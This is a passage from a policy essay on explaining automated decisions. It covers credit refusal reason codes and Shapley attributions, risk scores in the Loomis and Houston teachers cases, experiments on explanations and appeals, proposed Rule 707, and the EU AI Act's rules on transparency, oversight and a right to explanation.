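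Regulation B does not prescribe a method for choosing the principal reasons, but its official interpretation gives two examples for lenders that use points. A lender can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The table applies both methods to an invented applicant whose lender requires 50 points.

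| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 10 | 24 | 18 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 20 | 28 | 40 |

Compared with people who barely passed, she fell short by 14 points on credit history and 8 on credit use, so credit history comes first. Compared with all applicants, she fell short by 8 points on credit history and 20 on credit use, so credit use comes first. Both rankings are accurate, and both methods appear in the official interpretation. If the notice lists both factors, only their order changes. But if there are twenty factors and the notice has room for only a few reasons, the choice of comparison can determine which reasons she is given.

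### From attributions to reasons

A lender can't read points off a table for a complex model, so it needs another way to rank the factors. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a method based on Shapley values, and the bank later applied for a patent. As Shanklin and colleagues describe it, the software first combines related inputs into factors that an applicant can understand, so several measures of past borrowing might become "credit history". It then calculates each factor's share relative to an approved reference profile, and the notice names the factors with the largest shares.

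The lender must again choose, this time a reference profile. The Wells Fargo researchers discuss several options and illustrate the method with a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each input. Shanklin and colleagues argue for someone closer to the borderline, because a notice should explain why the lender did not approve this applicant, and a strong profile sets a higher standard than she had to meet. Suppose borderline customers earn about $60,000 and the reference profile has an income of $120,000. The notice could then tell an applicant who earns $70,000 that her income was a principal reason for the refusal, even though people who earned less got the loan.

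A good reference profile does not solve every problem. In another example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise an applicant's risk of default only if they occur together. Overdue payments and recent credit applications each raise it on their own. Risk in the table is in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment.

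| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in risk if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of available credit | 2 | 4 |
| Overdue payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit applications | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list the overdue payments and the recent applications, because they have the largest shares. But if the figure for credit use were wrong, correcting it would reduce her risk by 4, more than correcting either listed factor would. If she needed a reduction of 3.5 to qualify, then she was refused because of the mistake, and the notice gave her no reason to check that entry.

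Ranking factors by the last column would avoid this problem but could miss factors that matter together. Some models add a penalty if either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, improving only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor would seem to matter. Shanklin and colleagues therefore do not propose a general replacement for Shapley shares. They ask lenders to justify using a division of responsibility to decide what the applicant learns.

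Requiring reasons to be accurate does not resolve this either. Shanklin and colleagues show that common tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and their credit example can illustrate how. One notice lists the applicant's overdue payments and recent applications, and another lists her short credit history and overdue payments. One test replaces the listed factors with those of the reference profile. Her risk falls by 5.5 points for the first notice and 7 for the second, so the second seems more faithful. Another test keeps the listed factors and replaces all the others. The first notice then accounts for 5.5 of the 9.5 points that separate her from the reference profile, and the second for only 3, because a short history has no effect without high credit use. A lender that reports a successful faithfulness test should therefore say which test it used.

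### What remains of the US guidance

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) addressed complex models in two circulars. Circular 2022-03 stated that a lender cannot excuse an inadequate notice by saying its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand, according to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault. Circular 2023-03 covered the proper use of sample forms for the notices. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, when the bureau withdrew 67 documents during a review of all its guidance. The withdrawal is not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025).

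The duty that the circulars described remains in force despite their withdrawal. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the statute and the official interpretation of Regulation B still apply. Neither contains an exception for models that the lender does not understand, so a lender that relied on one would take a considerable risk. But applicants and their lawyers can no longer cite a current CFPB document that says so plainly.

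Another change may affect applicants more. In April 2026, the CFPB issued a rule removing the effects test from Regulation B. Under that test, a practice could be discriminatory because of its unequal effect on a protected group, even if the lender did not intend it. Lenders must still send notices, and they still may not treat people differently because of a protected characteristic. But a notice that names a seemingly neutral factor may now be less useful to an applicant who suspects discrimination, because she can no longer rely on the factor's unequal effect alone under Regulation B.

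Bank regulators also give banks guidance on understanding their own models. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* covers statistical models and most other AI, but excludes generative AI and AI agents. When a bank cannot practically evaluate a model's theory, the agencies suggest using measures of interpretability or comparing the model with others. A bank that buys a model without receiving its code should still learn about its design, training data and performance.

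The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it, although regulators can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, and the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

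This guidance offers applicants little direct protection. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and gives examples such as financial losses and errors in a bank's accounts. When a bank wrongly refuses a reliable borrower, it loses only some interest. The guidance also does not mention notices to applicants, so a bank could follow all of it and still give applicants the wrong reasons for a refusal. However, the records it recommends could help an examiner check a bank's notices.

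### Scorecards and neural networks

Lenders probably refuse many applicants without using a neural network. They have long used scorecards and other simple methods, and Shanklin and colleagues describe the move to more complex models as recent. Górski reports that banks tend to choose simpler models that are accurate enough. He bases this on earlier research, including a 2022 study of banks and supervisors, and on his own experience. Neither he nor Shanklin and colleagues count the lenders that use neural networks. The Wells Fargo proposal shows that a large bank has taken an interest in explaining complex models, but it consists of a research paper and a patent application, which do not establish how the bank makes lending decisions.

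A lender whose model combines hundreds of decision trees would face much the same difficulties in choosing reasons for the notice as one using a neural network. With a scorecard, the lender can see how many points each factor contributed, but it still has to choose a comparison, as the two official methods showed. Simpler models do not guarantee clear letters because, according to Górski, banks use interpretability mainly to improve their models.

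### What the applicant can do with each explanation

An applicant may have to look for incorrect data or flaws in the decision logic. The FCA, the UK's financial regulator, used both kinds of mistake in an online experiment on explanations of credit decisions. The table compares how far three forms of explanation help applicants with these mistakes and with other tasks.

| Task | Reason code | Counterfactual explanation | Full formula and her own data |
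|---|---|---|---|
| Find incorrect data | Only under the factors it names | Only among the inputs it mentions | Yes, for every input |
| Find a flaw in the logic | Only if a named factor is obviously improper | Only if the stated change is obviously improper | Possible with a scorecard, very hard with a neural network |
| Improve the next application | Gives a topic but no amount | Gives a target, if the model stays the same | She can work out her own options |
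| Check the explanation | Requires the lender's method and reference profile | Requires a test on the same model | Requires other people's scores as well |

A copy of the applicant's file is still better than a formula for finding incorrect data, and in the EU she can request one under Article 15 of the GDPR. A formula is more useful for detecting discrimination, if it is short enough to read. With a scorecard, she could see at once whether she would have lost points for being a woman. She could not learn this from a neural network's formula, but an expert could test for it by running the network on many files and changing only the applicant's sex. Reason codes might not mention sex even if the model uses it.

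Counterfactual explanations are easier for an examiner to check than reason codes. If a lender claims that it would have approved an applicant if their income had been £45,000, the examiner can enter that income, leave everything else unchanged and run the model. This doesn't require understanding how the network works. To check a reason code, the examiner also has to know how the lender grouped the inputs, which reference profile it used and how it divided joint effects.

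An applicant does not have to receive all of this herself. In a case like CK's, the company could give her a copy of her data and several counterfactual explanations, while a court-appointed expert tested the formula in confidence against other customers' scores. The CJEU's judgment is compatible with this arrangement when a company claims a trade secret, but it does not require the court to order the test.

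## What do explanations change in courts and public authorities?

A judge's reasons have a legal force that a lender's usually lack. In Wisconsin, for example, a judge who sentences someone without explaining the reasoning makes an error that a higher court can correct. In Europe, the right to a fair trial includes a right to a reasoned judgment (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025, *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*). The losing party uses the reasons to decide whether to appeal, and the appeal court tests them. If some of the reasons come from a program, somebody has to be able to test those reasons too.

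Public authorities often have to give reasons as well, but German administrative law makes an exception for some automated decisions (Henning and Langenbach, 2024, *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*).

### Which programs courts use

The best-known risk scores in criminal justice use simpler methods than neural networks. COMPAS, which US courts and prisons use to estimate whether someone will reoffend, rates people from one to ten. Its developer's 2015 manual describes the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of a few factors, including age, age at first arrest and history of violence. A person could follow that calculation if the company published the weights. The Public Safety Assessment, which many US courts use when deciding on bail, is a public points table.

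The neural networks used in courts are mainly language models. The District Court of Rotterdam has piloted one that helps judges write criminal verdicts. In Brazil, a system called INACIA uses a language model to sort cases by whether they have a basis in law and write reasons for its classification. Individual judges have also used ChatGPT on their own initiative. In 2024, a Dutch judge in Gelderland used it to estimate how long solar panels last, and disclosed this in the judgment.

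Most of these systems assist judges rather than replace them, and they differ in what they explain. ADELE, a pilot for Italian and Bulgarian judges, can predict the outcome of a case but explains only how the system works in general. INACIA gives reasons for each case, but a language model writes them, so they may not match what determined the classification.

### A secret score at sentencing

The leading US decision on risk scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high risk on all three scales. The report also warned that the scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence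 should be or whether an offender should go to prison. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), the developer also says he did not design COMPAS for sentencing.

The judge still mentioned the assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history under supervision, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

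Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he could not check the score's accuracy because the method was a trade secret. An expert witness testified that the judge did not know how COMPAS compared Loomis with other people, or even whether those people came from Wisconsin, New York or California. According to Midpage's *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, the prosecution replied that Loomis had the report, with his scores and the answers behind them, and could challenge any mistakes.

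The Supreme Court largely accepted this reply. Loomis could check his answers and his criminal record, even though he could not check how COMPAS turned them into a score. The court allowed judges to consider the scores, but a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must explain which other factors support the sentence. The report must also carry warnings. According to the legal software company CloudNine, the first is that the developer has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors.

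A judge learns from these warnings that the score may be unreliable, but they do not help her find out whether it is wrong in the case before her. The general notices about AI mistakes discussed in the section on checking have the same limitation, and there is little evidence that those notices help.

The sentencing judge later said that he had used COMPAS only to corroborate his findings and would have imposed the same sentence without it. Nobody can verify this, and even he may not have known. A score that matches a judge's first impression can make him more confident in it, even if he would give the same reasons without the score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the majority, but wrote in her concurrence to *State v. Eric L. Loomis* that a judge who considers such a tool must put a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. She wanted this to cover the tool's strengths and weaknesses,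 which is difficult for a judge who doesn't know how it works.

### Teachers' scores that nobody could replicate

The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas took a stricter view of secrecy a year later in a public employment case, *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The case concerned EVAAS, a statistical model that the software company SAS ran for Houston's schools. EVAAS compared growth in the test scores of a teacher's students with the state average. SAS then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and sorted teachers into five ratings. A result of −3.00 with a standard error of 1.50 gives −2.00, which is "below" average, while the same result with a standard error of 1.49 gives −2.01, which is "well below".

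The district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. It told some teachers that it was ending their contracts because of low student progress or value-added scores. SAS kept its equations and code secret from both the district and the teachers, and the district did not audit the scores. The district conceded that teachers could not replicate their own scores. The teachers' expert could not replicate them either, although he had far more access to the code than any teacher.

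Binding precedent required a public school to tell a teacher why she was dismissed in enough detail for her to show any error. The judge found strong evidence that the district had not done this. A data-entry mistake or a fault in the code could make a score wrong, and the district would not promptly correct a score even after someone found a mistake. The judge also wrote, in a passage quoted by Ravitch (2017) in *Audrey Amrein Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM*, that each score depended on the accuracy of all the others, so a teacher could not verify hers without the data behind everyone else's.

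The judge defined accuracy narrowly, as whether SAS had calculated the score correctly by its own method. He treated whether the score measured good teaching as a separate question, and ruled for the district on it because the constitutional standard allows a government to use fairly crude tools. A teacher could therefore insist on being able to check the calculation, but had to accept the score even if it measured her teaching poorly.

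The judge did not order SAS to reveal its secrets. According to Curmudgucation's *Houston Court Throws Out VAM* (2017), he thought the proper remedy was to overturn the policy of using secret scores for such decisions. The two sides settled in October 2017, before trial. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores while the scores remained unverifiable.

### What each court required people to be able to check

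| | Loomis | Houston teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the score | One factor among several | Stated ground for ending some contracts |
| What the person could check | His answers and criminal record | Too little to recalculate the score |
| What the court required | Warnings and independent reasons for the sentence | Enough detail to show an error |
| Result | The sentence stood | The claim could proceed, and the district settled |

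The scores' different roles partly explain the disagreement. The Texas judge described *Loomis* as a case about a factor that did not determine the result. But this distinction gives someone who may go to prison a weaker right to verify the score than someone who may lose a job.

Checking the inputs also helps less than the Wisconsin court assumed. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler described in 2017 how a New York prisoner, Glenn Rodríguez, found a wrong answer in his COMPAS assessment after a parole board refused to release him. Because the weights were secret, he couldn't show how much the mistake had affected his score.

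Explanation methods such as SHAP or LIME would have added little in either case. The Houston teachers needed the equations and other teachers' data to recalculate their scores, and the Austrian court's expert similarly wanted other customers' scores to test a credit formula. The teachers would also have had to take a feature attribution from SAS on trust.

### Whether judges follow risk scores

If judges ignored the scores, secrecy would matter less. Two field studies suggest that the answer differs between courts.

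Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received the Public Safety Assessment in only some bail cases. Their 2023 analysis found that the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what the arrested people did afterwards. A later analysis of the same trial found that it did not significantly improve the accuracy of cash bail decisions, and that following the assessment's recommendations mechanically would generally have produced worse decisions than the judge's own.

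Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges in Virginia gave more lenient sentences to defendants with low risk scores and harsher ones to those with high scores. However, judges often departed from the recommendations for young defendants, whose age gave them high scores. They may have considered youth a reason for leniency whatever the risk, which is a legitimate aim in sentencing but not part of a prediction of reoffending. Using the scores did not detectably reduce imprisonment or reoffending.

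Neither study tested whether explanations help judges notice a wrong score. Both tools used points that a judge could read, and neither study compared judges who saw the reasons for a score with judges who saw only the score. That comparison would be harder to make in courts than in medicine, because nobody can observe whether a person in prison would have reoffended if released.

### Explanations, trust and appeals

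More evidence exists about how explanations affect the people who receive a decision. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release dated November 2026, describes an experiment in which researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

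On a seven-point scale, cognitive trust, meaning confidence that the process was reliable, rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Affective trust, which is more emotional, rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 with an account of how the AI worked and 4.33 with an account of the recommendation. Both of these lower averages were still above the midpoint of the scale, so many participants probably still wanted to appeal. Participants had no lawyer, legal costs or real sentence to consider, so their answers are a poor guide to how many people would actually appeal.

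According to the researchers, a feeling of being respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. The explanation of how the AI worked discouraged appeals nearly as much as the explanation of the recommendation, although it contained much less information that could help someone decide whether the ruling was wrong.

Henning and Langenbach tested reasons for administrative decisions with 4,250 adults in Germany. Each participant read about an asylum seeker who wanted to move to another centre, a mother applying for a daycare place and a student applying for a master's programme. The decision letter came from either a human official or an automated system, and the researchers varied the reasons in it.

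In the daycare case, the least detailed explanation stated only that the authority allocated places under the applicable regulations. Another added the general criteria. The two most detailed explanations also addressed the mother's own case. One stated that the centres she had chosen were full, and the other that she could have got a place if she had considered centres further away. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the average fairness rating, on a seven-point scale, compared with a letter that gave no reasons.

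| Reasons in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reference to the regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General criteria | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Criteria and a counterfactual explanation | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Criteria and the cause of the decision | +0.82 | +1.22 |

When no reasons were given, participants rated automated decisions nearly 0.6 points less fair than human ones. With either kind of individual reason, the gap shrank to about 0.2 points. The reference to the regulations also made decisions seem fairer, although it contained no information about the case. When a human decided on the university application, participants rated the decision about as fair with this reference as with individual reasons.

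The researchers wrote all of these reasons themselves, rather than taking them from a working system, so that they could compare human and automated decisions. This was a sensible design for studying perceptions, but it also means that a reason can make a decision seem fairer without anyone having checked whether it is true. The participants judged other people's cases, and someone whose own child had been refused a place might have been harder to satisfy.

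### Are fewer appeals a good result?

Appeals take time and money, so a court benefits if explanations dissuade people from bringing hopeless ones. But explanations would do harm if they also dissuaded people whose rulings were wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 unfavourable rulings are wrong, and 60% of the losing parties appeal, whether or not the ruling was right. If an explanation lowers this to 45% in both groups, there will be 135 fewer hopeless appeals, but also 15 fewer appeals against wrong rulings. An explanation that helped people recognise errors would reduce hopeless appeals and increase appeals against wrong rulings.

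Neither experiment separated correct decisions from wrong ones, so neither can show whether an explanation would discourage justified appeals and complaints or unfounded ones. The medical studies give some reason for concern, because lay people who saw a fluent rationale for a wrong diagnosis accepted it more often, and a litigant usually knows even less about how a court's program works than a patient knows about skin moles. To evaluate its explanations properly, a court would have to track how many successful appeals it still received and review some of the cases that nobody appealed.

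### What contestation is for

Whether an unverified explanation is acceptable also depends on why people should be able to contest a decision. Under EU law, explanations should enable contestation, but the law does not specify what contestation should achieve. Metikoš and van Domselaar examine four theories of fair procedure that differ on this point.

The economic theory, which Metikoš and van Domselaar take from the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, favours the procedure with the lowest total cost, counting the cost of running it and the harm from wrong decisions. A litigant's objection is valuable if it corrects a mistake, so an unfaithful explanation is of little use, because it may lead the litigant to attack a factor that hardly affected the output. But if faithful explanations are expensive, the theory can justify an opaque program that saves more than its mistakes cost, particularly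 in minor cases. Metikoš and van Domselaar reply that a program can repeat the same small mistake in very many cases.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin rejected this kind of trade. In his view, a person whose case is legally right is entitled to win even if society loses by it. He did not think anyone was entitled to the most accurate procedure possible, since courts compete with other public needs for money. His theory also supports faithful explanations, because they help correct errors. But it would give a reason not to replace a neural network with a simpler, readable model if that led to more wrong judgments.

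Under a third theory, contestation is valuable because it shows respect for people who can reason about their own case. In line with this theory, Zerilli and colleagues argue that people hold machines to a double standard. Like Górski, they point out that a judge must give reasons but doesn't have to report her actual thinking. A plausible account of the AI's output might therefore be enough for litigants to take part in the debate.

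This comparison works for only some uses of AI. If a language model drafts part of a judgment, a litigant can check the facts against the file and the citations against the law without knowing how the model produced them. He could also have checked ChatGPT's estimate for the solar panels against the manufacturer's figures. But if the judge's reason is that COMPAS rated the defendant a high risk, that reason is only as reliable as the score. The defendant can't test the score by arguing about it, and a merely plausible explanation of it would not help him.

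The fourth theory, which Metikoš and van Domselaar call relational, holds that the way authorities treat people shows them whether they count as equals. Under this theory, it matters whether the court listened and whether the litigant could understand what was happening. This fits the Dublin finding about respect. The theory does not necessarily require faithful explanations, because a court can seem caring and fair while giving a false account of its software.

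Metikoš and van Domselaar warn that explanations can act as "procedural sedatives" when they make a procedure feel fairer while an injustice continues, for example when a court assures someone that a discriminatory profile is unbiased. They still prefer the relational theory because it takes account of litigants who lack money, time or technical knowledge, but they add that people must have an effective chance to find errors. Explanations in court should therefore be specific to the case, understandable and faithful, even if this sometimes means using a simpler and less accurate model.

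The demand for faithfulness comes from the concern with correct outcomes added to the relational theory, so someone who accepts only the original theory could reject the demand. A good reply is that a litigant who found out that the court had given him a false explanation would hardly feel respected, so an unfaithful explanation conveys respect only as long as he doesn't know it is false.

A faithful explanation is still not enough to contest a decision effectively. The theorems about refused loan applicants showed that it often cannot establish that a particular decision was wrong, and few litigants or lawyers can audit a program. A right to an explanation would help them more if it came with access to an independent expert and to the data needed for a test, which the Houston teachers lacked.

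### Should judges disclose how they used AI?

Some legal scholars want judges' duty to give reasons to cover their use of AI. A judge would have to state which system and version she used, at what stage, how she checked the output and whether it changed her view of the case. If she used a language model, she would also have to disclose her prompts and mark the passages it wrote. UNESCO's 2024 draft guidelines for courts contain similar recommendations. A more ambitious version of the proposal would require her to explain how the system works and why it produced the output.

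Some of this information would be useful and easy to provide. If judges name the system in a judgment and mark the passages it generated, litigants know which facts and citations to check first, and an appeal court can ask for the stored prompts. Without this disclosure, litigants may never suspect that a program was involved.

Requiring judges to give a technical explanation is much harder to justify. They rarely have the training, and a post-hoc explanation may be unfaithful even if an expert prepares it. Long technical passages could obscure the reasons that matter to the parties. They could also shift responsibility from the company that built the program to the judge, who would have to defend a design she didn't choose. In Brazil and Mexico, which already require more detailed reasoning, parties have often appealed solely on the ground that the reasons were inadequate. Such explanations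 and appeals take time, and saving time is usually the main argument for using AI in courts.

A judge may also not know whether the AI changed her mind. The judge in *Loomis* was confident that it had not. To get better evidence, a court could have judges record a provisional view before they see the output, though this would take up some of the time the AI saves. Alternatively, the court could keep records of how it bought, tested and used the system, so that a reviewer can examine the whole process without relying on the judge's memory.

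### Proposed Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence

A party to a court case can also submit AI output as evidence. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party calling an expert witness in a US federal court must show that the expert's testimony probably rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and that the expert has applied those methods reliably to the case. A party might avoid this test by submitting a program's output without an expert, and the other side would then have nobody to cross-examine about it.

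In August 2025, the federal judiciary's rules committee published a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. It would apply the requirements of Rule 702 to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The public could comment until 16 February 2026. The Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court would still have to approve the rule, and Congress could block it, so it could not take effect before December 2027.

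The proposal requires proof of reliability but not specifically an explanation of the output. A party might meet it with error rates from tests on similar cases, even if nobody could say why the program produced this result. Secrecy could still count against a party, because it is hard to show that a program applied its method reliably if its developer won't let anyone examine it.

Rule 707 would not have helped Loomis even in federal court, because the Federal Rules of Evidence generally do not apply to sentencing or bail hearings, where courts most often use risk scores.

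## What do AI laws require of explanations and human review?

Proposed Rule 707 concerns what a party must prove in court. The EU's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, imposes duties that begin when a company designs a system. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include many programs for credit scoring, hiring, welfare benefits, courts and medicine. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. If a software company sells a credit model to a bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

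Four articles deal most directly with explanations and human review. The table gives their dates after the EU amended the act in July 2026.

| Article | Who owes the duty | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Instructions and enough transparency for deployers to interpret outputs | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 14 | Provider | A design that people can oversee and override | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
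| 26 | Deployer | Competent oversight, monitoring, logs and notice to the people concerned | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 86 | Deployer | An explanation for the affected person, on request | 2 August 2026, at least formally |

Where there are two dates, the earlier applies to the sensitive uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and the later applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices.

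### Instructions that let deployers interpret outputs

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy in tests and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also describe how well the system performs for particular groups of people. A hospital could learn from this, for example, that a program misses more tumours in older patients.

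The article's requirements on explanations are more qualified. "Where applicable", the instructions must describe the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output, and must help deployers interpret that output. The article does not require a heat map, a feature attribution or any other particular kind of explanation. A provider could argue that clear error rates and an account of what each score means are enough.

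The instructions must also be correct. For example, a statement that a heat map shows what determined the diagnosis is false if the map stays the same after someone randomises the network's weights. But Article 13 does not require providers to run this test or publish its result, and a hospital cannot run it without access to the weights.

### Oversight and automation bias

Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the European Commission's *Article 14* describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically.

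Awareness is a modest goal, and a provider might try to satisfy this part of the article with an on-screen warning. As the section on checking explained, there is little evidence that general warnings change decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether it is enough to require awareness of the bias without regulating the bias itself. They also criticise the focus on providers, because the work setting contributes to the bias too. The developer of a chest X-ray program, for instance, does not decide how many patients a doctor sees in a day.

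Article 14 explicitly requires people to verify an output only for remote biometric identification, or recognising people at a distance, for example from camera footage. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This rule does not apply to police, migration, border and asylum uses if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. For a loan or a diagnosis, the article requires that a person can override the output, but not that anyone checks it against other evidence.

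### What the deployer has to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the system's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that lets its radiologists overrule a program but gives them no time to examine the images would struggle to show that it supports them. A deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. If it uses an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people, it must also tell them that it is using AI. Without this notice, they might never think to ask for an explanation.

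Article 26 requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for a suitable period of at least six months, as far as the logs are under their control. If a patient complains a year after a missed tumour, the log may no longer exist, unless other law or the system's purpose requires the hospital to keep it longer. Article 26 does not require the log to include the explanation the doctor saw, so a hospital that wants to keep the explanation may need to save it separately.

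IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written by someone who helps organisations prepare for the act, reports that deployers often mistake these duties for the provider's. The provider cannot do all of them, because it does not know whether the deployer's staff read the output, checked it or simply accepted it.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives affected persons a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, these must cover the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

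Article 86 does not expressly require an explanation of the model's calculation. Suppose a local authority refuses a benefit because a program rated the claimant ineligible. The authority could accurately describe the program's role without knowing how the program reached its rating. It is less clear whether the "main elements" include the factors behind the rating. If they do not, the explanation could say only that the program rated the claimant ineligible, which would not help the claimant find a mistake. Hospes, Müller and colleagues point out in *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025) that the article gives no detailed instructions on what information organisations must provide.

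The right to explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that people make with the help of AI. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) describes this as its main advantage over the GDPR, whose corresponding right usually covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. For example, a public body might use a program to flag people for suspected fraud, and officials then investigate them. The GDPR right may not apply if the officials make the real decision, but the public body could still have to explain the program's role under Article 86.

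Article 86 does not cover most medical AI. It applies only to systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The annex includes programs that assess eligibility for public healthcare services, set prices for life and health insurance, or triage emergency patients. It does not include programs that read X-rays or classify moles, which can be high-risk under Annex I because they are medical devices. A customer whose health insurance premium rises because of a risk model could therefore have a right to an explanation under Article 86, but a patient would not if a diagnostic program missed their tumour.

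The July amendments may also reduce providers' duties for medical devices. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the European Commission may now limit some duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14, where product safety law offers at least equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and duties this affects. This power does not cover the duties in Article 26.

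Article 86 also applies only "to the extent" that other EU law does not already provide the same right, so Górski thinks it does not apply to credit scoring. But under that wording it may still apply in part. If the other law entitles a refused applicant to the logic of the score but not to an account of how the loan officer used it, she could argue that Article 86 entitles her to that account.

Another exception covers systems that do not pose a significant risk, for example because they only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare an assessment. AlgoSoc warns that organisations may use this exception to avoid classifying their systems as high-risk, which would leave nobody with a right to an explanation under Article 86. This is less of a danger for credit scores, because the act does not allow the exception for systems that profile people.

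Article 86 also does not entitle anyone to a new decision or a human review. The GDPR gives some people a right to human intervention, and Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025) note in *The Right to Explanation* that the EU's platform work directive combines an explanation with a detailed right to human review. Under the AI Act, providers and deployers organise human oversight themselves.

### Does Article 86 already apply?

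White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most high-risk duties would have started. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the act still generally applies from 2 August 2026. The amendments postpone only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 13, 14 and 26. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it formally took effect on 2 August 2026.

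It is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. It refers to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, but the rule that classifies those systems as high-risk is in Article 6, which the EU has postponed until December 2027. A claimant could argue that the list itself is enough to identify the systems, but a deployer could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rule applies. Kowalski (2026) reports that the European Commission's guidance on classification was also still a draft in August.

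Article 111 creates a bigger obstacle. For high-risk systems on the market or in use before the postponed rules begin, the act applies to providers and deployers only if the design changes significantly from that date on. The date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027, so all those in use today predate the rules. Read literally, Article 111 means that Article 86 does not yet bind their deployers, and that a private company using an unchanged system might never have to comply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

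Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* criticised this gap before the EU adopted the amendments. A later starting date widens the gap, because more systems will be on the market by then. For now, someone harmed by an AI-assisted decision can mention Article 86 in a letter at little risk, but should base the request on the GDPR wherever possible.

### The deployer explains, but the provider has the evidence

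Suppose a landlord refuses a tenant because of a score from a program the landlord bought, and some law requires the landlord to explain the refusal. The landlord has the score, the instructions and perhaps a few reasons the program displays, while the provider has the weights, the training data and the test results. Dirutigliano and Baldini cite Jenna Burrell's distinction between three causes of opacity, all of which the landlord may face at once: company secrecy, users' lack of technical knowledge, and systems too complex for anyone to understand.

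The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to write technical documentation that covers the system's general logic, its main design choices and the relevance of different parameters. Providers must also assess in it which oversight measures are necessary, including tools that help deployers interpret outputs. The documentation is mainly for authorities and the bodies that certify products. Article 13 entitles deployers only to the instructions for use, and Article 86 gives affected persons no access to either document.

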